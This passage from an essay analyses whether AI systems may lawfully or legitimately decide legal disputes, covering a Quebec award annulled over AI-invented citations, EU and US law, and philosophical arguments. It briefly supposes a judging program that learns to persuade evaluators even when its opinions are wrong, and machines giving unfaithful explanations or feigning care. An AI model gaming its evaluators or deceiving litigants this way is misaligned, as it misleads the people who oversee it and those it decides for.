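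Reversals still provide useful examples. In a published reversal, the appeal judges explain what went wrong, and ten reversals for the same reason suggest a fault in the method. A sudden rise in reversals after a court adopts a new system is also a warning, provided the cases, the cost of appealing and the appeal judges' standards have stayed the same. Even then, people might appeal more often because a machine had decided. The appeal figures in the JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan have similar limits. Measuring the error rate would again require a random sample of decisions, including those nobody appealed.

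Challenges to arbitration awards reveal even less, because courts generally don't ask whether the arbitrator was right. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court repeated the rule that even a legally tenuous award stands unless it has one of a few listed defects. If no court ever overturned an award from the AI Arbitrator, that would mainly show that its awards had avoided those defects.

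### An award annulled in Quebec

That judgment, of 22 April 2026, annulled an arbitral award because of AI's part in it. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported case of its kind. The case did not involve the American Arbitration Association's system. A care provider had claimed C$1,225,000 from a Quebec health authority, which replied that the contract's 90-day limit for disputing the authority's refusal had expired about two and a half years earlier. The arbitrator agreed and dismissed the claim.

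Every legal authority in arbitrator Michel Jeanniot's award was fictitious, including three court decisions and an article attributed to a real professor. Jeanniot said he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool for supporting authorities, "without any intention of altering the substance of the reasoning". He had not checked them. The court concluded on the balance of probabilities that he had delegated part of his decision.

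The judge reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to have that person decide. Writing out reasons is part of deciding, because decision-makers often discover through writing that their first impression was wrong. The duty to keep deliberations secret also exists to ensure that the award reflects only the arbitrator's opinion. A clerk or a reliable program may help, but the arbitrator must remain responsible for the reasoning.

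The dismissal may well have been correct. The same court rejected the argument that the 90-day limit was contrary to public policy, noting that Quebec's Court of Appeal had already accepted similar notice requirements, but it still annulled the award. A party in Quebec can therefore have a right to a human's own decision even if the machine's answer was correct. Mayer Brown explains that under English law a party must also show substantial injustice, meaning that the arbitrator might well have reached a different result, so a similar award might have survived in London.

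Parties who use the AI Arbitrator would find the Quebec argument harder to make, since they have agreed to a machine's preliminary decision and a human who reviews it. They could still complain if the human didn't do the agreed review, but this would be difficult to prove. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect overreliance on AI without something as obvious as invented citations. Careless arbitrators will leave less evidence as models make fewer such mistakes.

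### What the law requires

As of late 2026, the main legal rules differ in whether they call for a human to decide, a human to review, or only an explanation:

| | Human decider | Human review | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | By default, with three exceptions | Yes, under two of the exceptions | Of the logic involved |
| EU AI Act | Only in a non-binding recital | Yes, by someone able to override the system | Of the system's role, on request |
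| European Convention on Human Rights, Article 6 | Probably, in ordinary courts | Can be enough when an official body decides first | Reasons for the judgment |
| *State v. Loomis* (Wisconsin) | Yes, at sentencing | Not separately | The judge's reasons, but not how the score works |
| Quebec arbitration | Yes, the arbitrator the parties chose | Not enough by itself | Reasons, where the parties agreed to them |

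**Data protection.** Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are needed for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. A national parliament could therefore authorise a machine to decide small claims without violating Article 22, if the safeguards were good enough. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Criminal courts come under a separate directive with a similar rule.

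In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed much of the gap left by the word "solely", which might seem to let any human signature defeat the right. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that lenders used when deciding on loans. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a judgment drafted by a system could count as an automated decision if officials almost always sign such drafts. The test is how much the output influences decisions in practice, so a court using such a system would need figures on how often officials override the drafts to know whether they count as automated decisions.

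The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes as high-risk any system meant to help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The same applies to systems used in a similar way in arbitration and other out-of-court procedures whose outcomes have legal effects. Purely administrative tools, such as a program that removes names from judgments, are excluded. A recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding, states that the final decision must remain a human activity. The binding text sets a weaker requirement, that people oversee a high-risk system, understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to defer to it and be able to disregard its output.

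*Better together* finds that the Act only partly supports the purposes of oversight, in part because it doesn't regulate how long oversight should last or how organisations should arrange it. A court could appoint a qualified reviewer with full power to override the system, but assign the reviewer too many cases to use that power.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 and EU legislators backed in 2026 move the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as judging. Since February 2025, EU law has also banned using only a profile or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment based on facts linked to criminal activity.

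**Fair trial.** Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. The article doesn't contain the word "human", but its drafters in 1950 had no reason to add it. In a 2020 case about irregular judicial appointments in Iceland, the European Court of Human Rights said that a tribunal must consist of judges chosen for technical competence and moral integrity. A program might be technically competent, but it is hard to see how anyone could select it for moral integrity.

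The court has long accepted that an administrative body can decide first without meeting Article 6's standards, provided that a proper tribunal can then reconsider the facts and the law. A machine could perhaps decide parking fines or benefit claims on the same terms. An ordinary criminal court has to meet the standards from the start, so a later appeal to a human judge would probably not be enough to make a machine's verdict comply. Robodebt is a reason for caution even about fines and benefits, since a right to full review does little for people who can't use it.

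**The United States.** Eric Loomis received a six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin after the judge saw his COMPAS score. He argued that this denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because the company that produced COMPAS kept the calculation secret and he couldn't challenge it. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016. It held that judges may consider such a score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They must also explain the other factors that independently support the sentence, and reports containing the score must warn them about its limits. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so *Loomis* binds only Wisconsin's courts.

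Loomis therefore had a human decide his case and give reasons, but he got no explanation of the score. The safeguard relies on judges knowing what influenced them and saying so. The federal judges in the war crimes experiment said nothing about sympathy, which gives little reassurance that judges do this.

For civil and administrative decisions, American courts usually apply a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the burden on the government. The test doesn't mention a human decision-maker. A machine with a proven low error rate could do well on the second factor, at least in small disputes, which is another reason the absence of published validation matters. But courts have also required an impartial decision-maker, and have always assumed this would be a person.

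In February 2026, in the election case *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit commented on judges' use of AI. The trial judge had told a newspaper that he had used AI to help with a Texas election law case, possibly this one. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* reports that the appeals court quoted a senator's view that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" and added that the public must not perceive judges as outsourcing their judgment to such tools.

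This was a comment, not a ruling, so it gives litigants no enforceable right to a human decider. Its second half may also discourage disclosure. A judge who wants to avoid the perception can use AI less or stop talking about it, and a litigant usually could not tell which he had done.

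## Arguments for and against requiring a human judge

Stern (2024), an appeal judge in New South Wales, reports in *Commentary on John Tasioulas* that there is a strong belief in most jurisdictions that AI should not replace judges, at least for the present. If the only objection is that machines make too many mistakes, it will no longer hold once they make fewer than judges do. Other objections would apply even to a machine that made no mistakes.

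### Taking part through argument

Lon Fuller, in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), defined adjudication by how people take part in it. People take part in an election by voting, in a contract by negotiating, and in a court case by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. This participation is meaningful only if the arguments can affect the decision, and litigants can't tell whether they did unless the judge gives reasons that respond to them. By this definition, a procedure that ignores arguments is not adjudication, even if it settles disputes well.

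Tasioulas (2024) draws on Fuller in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* and adds that the reasons given for a decision let a litigant check it against the law and assure her that it didn't match the law by luck.

Fuller's argument supports requiring a human judge only if machines cannot respond to arguments. A machine might be able to, and an auditor could test this by removing one argument from a file and checking whether the decision changes. If good arguments reliably change the machine's decisions and bad ones don't, the litigant's participation has the effect Fuller required, even if philosophers disagree about whether the machine understood her. A human judge who decides before the hearing does not meet his standard.

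The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that applying a law to a person is unlike deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, because a person has her own view of what she did and what the law requires. According to *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025), he concludes that the court should inform and consult her about how it will find the facts and apply the law, and that treating her as a mere thing to be decided upon wrongs her even when the court reaches the right answer.

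But a court could consult her in all these ways and still let a machine decide. It could also employ a human judge who hears 60 eviction cases in a morning and hardly looks at the tenants. Waldron's argument supports requiring a human judge only if respecting someone's point of view requires a judge who also has a point of view. Tasioulas defends a view close to this.

### A judge who answers for the decision

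Tasioulas deliberately focuses on the rule of law, a value that machines might seem to serve better than people do. He uses the term in a narrow sense, which requires, for example, that laws be public, clear and stable, and that officials follow them. He thinks the rule of law matters mainly because it respects rational autonomy, the capacity to step back from one's inclinations, weigh reasons and act on them.

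A human judge commits herself to the law, to deciding according to it, and to a particular decision, and she can weigh up whether to make each commitment. She can therefore take responsibility for the decision and answer for it to the person who lost. Tasioulas argues that a machine can't commit itself to anything, because it can't weigh up whether it should. Someone who loses before a machine therefore misses something valuable, even if the result is correct.

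He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge even when they know the judge might make more errors. Like the ratings of John Smith's cases, this shows what people want but not whether they have good reason to want it.

One reply is that the people who chose the system, its training data and its uses can answer for those choices. Tasioulas agrees that they bear real responsibility, but thinks it differs in kind from a judge's. Designers answer in a general way to everyone affected, often for decisions they didn't foresee, while a judge answers to a particular person for a particular decision.

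That difference is real, but it may matter less in practice. A litigant generally can't sue a judge over a ruling, and most judges won't discuss their rulings afterwards. The losing party usually gets written reasons and a chance to appeal, and a court could offer both with a machine's decision. Tasioulas says that human judging at least keeps open the possibility of something better. He doesn't say how much that possibility is worth, and he accepts that greater accuracy or lower costs could outweigh it in some kinds of cases.

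### A judge who could be in the dock

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves. A juror who convicts someone of theft could one day stand trial under the same law, so her verdict is part of how citizens govern themselves. Nobody can put a machine in prison, so it can't take part in this self-government. They conclude that courts won't be ready for robot judges until robots can also be defendants.

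In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) say that the case for human judges would hold even if machines became better judges by every utilitarian measure. They add that judges can show mercy more easily when they can imagine themselves in the defendant's place, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that reversible roles are only a means to other ends, which machine judges might serve in another way. One such end might be to stop powerful people from imposing treatment they would never accept themselves. A legislature could pursue that end by subjecting its own members to the same machine.

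Human judges don't always meet the standard of reversible roles either. Judges who are citizens decide whether to deport other people but can't be deported themselves. A strict requirement of reversible roles would disqualify those judges too, though Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that this is a flaw in deportation hearings.

Whether mercy requires a human judge depends on what mercy is. Tasioulas points out that legal rules can include it, as when sentencing guidelines treat repentance as a reason for leniency. A machine could apply such a rule, but it couldn't forgive anyone if forgiveness has to come from someone who might have done the same thing. It is much less clear whether defendants are owed forgiveness as well as a shorter sentence.

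### How machine judges might change the law

In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman predict that machine judges will encourage "codified justice", which favours standardisation over discretion, across the whole legal system, at the expense of "equitable justice", which relies on moral judgment.

One of their examples is a law that defines murder as killing with a "malignant heart". A machine that works efficiently from measurable facts might struggle with that moral requirement. Lawmakers could come to see the human involvement needed to apply it as a waste of time, and redefine murder in terms the machine can handle. An audit wouldn't reveal the loss, because the machine would apply the new definition correctly. Solove and Matsumi (2024) similarly argue that relying too much on quantifiable data changes the nature of the decision.

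Standardisation can also be an improvement. Tasioulas recounts an American study of asylum applications assigned to judges at random, in which one judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent. An applicant before the first judge would probably gain from a more codified system.

Requiring a human judge also wouldn't prevent the change that Re and Solow-Niederman predict. Judges who depend on a machine's analysis would have much the same reason to prefer laws that the machine can apply. Re and Solow-Niederman see problems with dividing the work between humans and machines. They think the most promising response is for government to do more to shape the market for these systems.

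### Judging the opinion, not the judge

In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) thinks that how a judge reaches a decision matters only as a means to good results. He proposes a contest named after John Henry, the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average judges each write opinions in the same ten cases. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who wrote them. The program passes if it persuades the panel at least as often as the average judge does.

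Volokh uses persuasion as the measure because lawyers disagree about which answers are correct, but each panel member can say whether an opinion convinced her. He argues that if she keeps finding a program's decisions right, she can't sensibly call it a bad judge. Disputes about facts need a different test, in which the organisers know which witnesses are lying and check whether the program identifies them.

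A program that passed would start by drafting opinions for judges. If the judges almost never had to revise its drafts, the court could promote it to judge, as a law firm promotes a reliable associate to partner. Businesses could try it first by agreeing to use it in arbitration.

Some critics object that a machine can't really follow rules. Volokh replies by imagining two machines. Judge Hal is programmed with the rules of law, while Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against precedent. If experts find that Robby's opinions fit the law better, Volokh would choose Robby. He likewise values a judge's oath and sense of responsibility because they lead to good decisions.

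The main weakness is that a program designed to write the most persuasive opinion may learn to persuade the panel even when the opinion is wrong. Even the Polish examiners at first found the models' failed judgments convincing. Volokh expects retired judges to resist manipulation, and they may be good at resisting emotional appeals, but they can't notice that an opinion omits an important document unless they also read the file.

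Ten cases would be far too few to test a program, though Volokh offers the number only as an illustration. If the average judge persuaded the panel in seven cases out of ten, a program that persuaded it only half the time would still have a 17 per cent chance of passing by luck. Using several hundred cases would largely remove that risk.

An average error rate also doesn't show who the mistakes harm. Suppose human judges and a machine would each get 1,000 out of 10,000 claims wrong. The judges' mistakes are scattered, but the machine misreads all 1,000 contracts translated from another language, so no immigrant with a translated contract can get a correct decision from it. Volokh also wants tests for prejudice, which could detect this problem if someone thought to include such contracts.

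### A right to a well-calibrated decision

The legal scholar Aziz Huq concluded that none of the principles he examined supports a general right to a human decision. He considered accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for individual treatment, and harmful effects on others. In his view, people have a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, and limits on machines should be based on what they technically can't do. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation, his idea of good calibration includes due process and privacy, so it is broader than the statistical criterion in the COMPAS dispute.

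In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq warns that individual appeals can increase the number of errors, and imagines wealthy parents challenging grades that their children deserved. Suppose a program gives 1,000 students low grades, 50 of them wrongly. Ten of those 50 students appeal, and human reviewers correct eight of their grades. Another 200 students with wealthy parents appeal low grades they deserved, and the reviewers wrongly raise 20. The number of wrong grades rises from 50 to 62.

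Huq wants reviews to examine the system's overall performance, not only individual cases. Robodebt supports his view, since for years successful appeals corrected individual debts but left the unlawful formula in use.

His proposal works best for predictions. In disputes about guilt, liability or what someone deserves, a court could check only whether the machine agrees with experts, so a machine that shares the experts' mistakes would still satisfy the right he proposes for litigants.

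Even a good system wrongs some people. A review of the grading program might show that about 50 students received the wrong grade without identifying them. Each of those students has a complaint that the program's overall record doesn't resolve.

### Perfectly predictable law

In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2025) addresses textualists, who think judges should follow the words of a law rather than lawmakers' unwritten intentions. He imagines a new country in 2030 where elected representatives write the laws and a language model called Judge.AI applies them. Anyone can describe a planned action and find out exactly how the model would rule on it.

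Kieffaber argues that predictability is textualism's only basic aim, and that Judge.AI would be more predictable than any existing court. He concludes that textualists should welcome it, and that those who object on moral grounds aren't really textualists.

Textualists must want more than predictability. If a program assigned a random verdict to every possible act, never changed it, and showed it to anyone who asked, it would be as predictable as Judge.AI. But no textualist would accept it, because its verdicts would have nothing to do with the words of the law. Kieffaber avoids this problem by assuming that Judge.AI interprets those words perfectly. A textualist can therefore accept his reasoning and still reject any real machine that misreads statutes or whose readings change with the next update.

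Judge.AI's promise also covers only the facts a person types in. A driver could ask whether she may drive 30 miles an hour on a certain road and learn that she may. If a police officer later says she drove 45, the earlier answer doesn't help her, because the model has to decide whom to believe.

### What an explanation is for

People on both sides want machines to explain their decisions, but for different reasons. Metikoš and van Domselaar compare utilitarian, rights-based and relational theories of fair procedure. They write about AI that assists judges, but the same issues arise when a machine decides alone.

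One issue is whether an explanation must be faithful, meaning that it shows what actually produced the result. Faithful explanations are difficult to produce for large neural networks, whose workings even experts can't easily interpret. A common method, LIME, makes small changes to the input, records how the output changes, and builds a simpler model that approximates that behaviour. Plausible explanations of the same system can contradict one another. A court could use a simpler system that it can explain faithfully, but such systems are sometimes less accurate.

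Utilitarians compare costs and benefits, and in Richard Posner's version a procedure should minimise the combined cost of wrong decisions and of running the courts. Suppose each explanation costs $20 and lets people correct 2 per cent of decisions. For 1,000 parking fines of $60, the explanations cost $20,000 and correct $1,200 in wrong fines. For 1,000 benefit claims worth $5,000 each, they cost the same but correct $100,000 in errors. Counting only this money, a utilitarian would explain the benefit decisions but not the fines.

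This tradeoff is harder to justify under rights-based theories. Ronald Dworkin held that people are entitled to win if the law is on their side, even if society as a whole is worse off. On his view, an explanation should help a litigant find errors in her own case. A false explanation would mislead her, and even a true one would not be worth having if the court had to use a much less accurate system to provide it.

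Other rights-based theorists, including Waldron, care more about dignity. For them, an explanation lets a litigant take part as a reasoning person. Litigants already argue with judges' stated reasons without knowing what actually persuaded the judge, so a plausible explanation from a machine may be enough.

Relational theorists think that people's self-respect depends partly on how public institutions treat them. They want explanations that the actual litigant can understand, even one with little education and no lawyer.

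| Theory | Purpose of an explanation | Must it be faithful? | Is it worth some accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Fewer errors at a reasonable cost | Only if that prevents enough errors | Only if total costs fall |
| Rights-based, for correct results | Finding errors in one's own case | Yes | Not if the risk of wrong decisions rises much |
| Rights-based, for dignity | Taking part in the argument | Not fully | No need, since a plausible one will do |
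| Relational | Being heard and respected as an equal | Not necessarily | No need, for the same reason |

Metikoš and van Domselaar favour the relational approach but add that explanations must be faithful, even at some loss of accuracy. They warn that unfaithful explanations could become "procedural sedatives" that make people feel fairly treated while the injustice continues. None of these theories requires a human to write the explanation. The relational approach comes closest, because under it litigants should feel that the authority cares about them, and a machine that only appeared to care would be deceiving them.

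### Fair to the public, accurate, and still not legitimate

Two quick arguments for machine judges are that people find them fair and that they are accurate. Neither is enough to establish legitimacy.

A machine can seem fair without being legitimate, just as a courteous judge can take bribes. Suppose a benefits tribunal uses a program that rejects claimants with foreign names if their payslips are incomplete, but accepts claimants with local names whose payslips are equally incomplete. The program politely and truthfully tells the rejected claimants what is missing, and they rate the procedure as very fair. The tribunal still has no right to reject them for missing information that it excuses in others.

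Relational theorists hold that a procedure is legitimate as well as popular if it really is impartial, respectful and trustworthy, and gives people a voice. The example doesn't refute them, because this program isn't impartial, but it shows that a survey can't establish whether a procedure has those qualities. An informed public vote to adopt a machine judge would be better evidence of legitimacy than high ratings, because voters would be authorising a procedure they understood.

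Accuracy alone is not enough to make an automated judge legitimate. Tasioulas describes Lex Machina, a system that reportedly predicts the results of American patent cases better than patent lawyers do, using data such as the names of the judges and law firms and the value of the claims. Suppose a court let a similar program decide cases, and an inventor with an invalid patent lost because her small law firm usually loses. The result would be correct, but the program would never have considered her patent, and nothing she said about it could have made a difference.

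Volokh could answer that such a program would fail his test in other cases, where a small firm had the better argument. But even a judge who is always right needs authority. A retired judge may know how much one of her neighbours owes another, but she can't order him to pay. Volokh accepts something similar for machines. He thinks the United States would generally have to amend its federal and state constitutions before appointing AI judges, and that such a large change should have very broad support.

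Accuracy still matters, since a lawfully appointed court that decided by tossing coins would have little claim to obedience.

### Which objections could a better machine answer?

Better machines could make fewer mistakes, show less bias and be harder to manipulate. They could meet Fuller's standard by responding reliably to good arguments. If researchers learned to identify what produces a machine's decisions, machines could also meet the demand for faithful explanations.

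Re and Solow-Niederman's worry could become more serious as automated adjudicators improve. The better a machine becomes at applying measurable criteria, the more tempted lawmakers are to drop the criteria that can't be measured.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson require that a judge be able to change places with a defendant, and no gain in accuracy would let a machine do that. It also would not satisfy Tasioulas, who thinks his objection would apply even to far more capable systems that pursue their goals without being able to question them. A machine that could decide for itself whether to commit to the law might satisfy him. But such a machine would be more like a new member of society than a better tool, and courts might have to consider putting it on trial. It might then also meet Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's condition.

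A machine's lack of legal authority has nothing to do with its quality. Only a change in the law can fix that.

### A human in every case, or the power to reach one?

Even if Tasioulas is right that people have reason to want a judge who answers to them, litigants should often be able to give that up, because much of the benefit is theirs. Someone with a $300 claim may prefer a machine's decision today to a judge's next spring. People already give up a judge's decision when they settle a case or choose not to contest a payment order.

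For these disputes, a right to appeal to a human judge seems to be enough. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* mentions one such design, where AI systems decide small cases and the parties can appeal to a human. The judge would have to decide the case afresh, because someone who only checks the machine's work isn't fully answerable for the result. Solove and Matsumi observe that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output.

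Litigants also have to be able to use this power, as Robodebt showed. Huq warns that appeals can add errors, which is a reason to check how judges decide them. But if appeals exist partly to give people a judge who answers for the decision, the risk of error doesn't justify abolishing them.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument concerns how citizens govern one another, so a single defendant can't waive a human judge on everyone's behalf. If the argument succeeds, it supports a human decision in every criminal case, whether or not the defendant asks for one. American practice already works roughly like this. A defendant can give up a jury trial and plead guilty, but a judge still has to accept the plea and pass sentence. Tasioulas also says that judges answer to the community in whose name they act, not only to the litigants, and this matters most when the community punishes someone.

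The option of going to a human judge could also become worthless if almost nobody used it. Tasioulas warns that people who no longer make real decisions may lose the ability to judge, and with it the ability to criticise the machine. A court could guard against this by sending a random share of cases to human judges, even when neither party asks for one.
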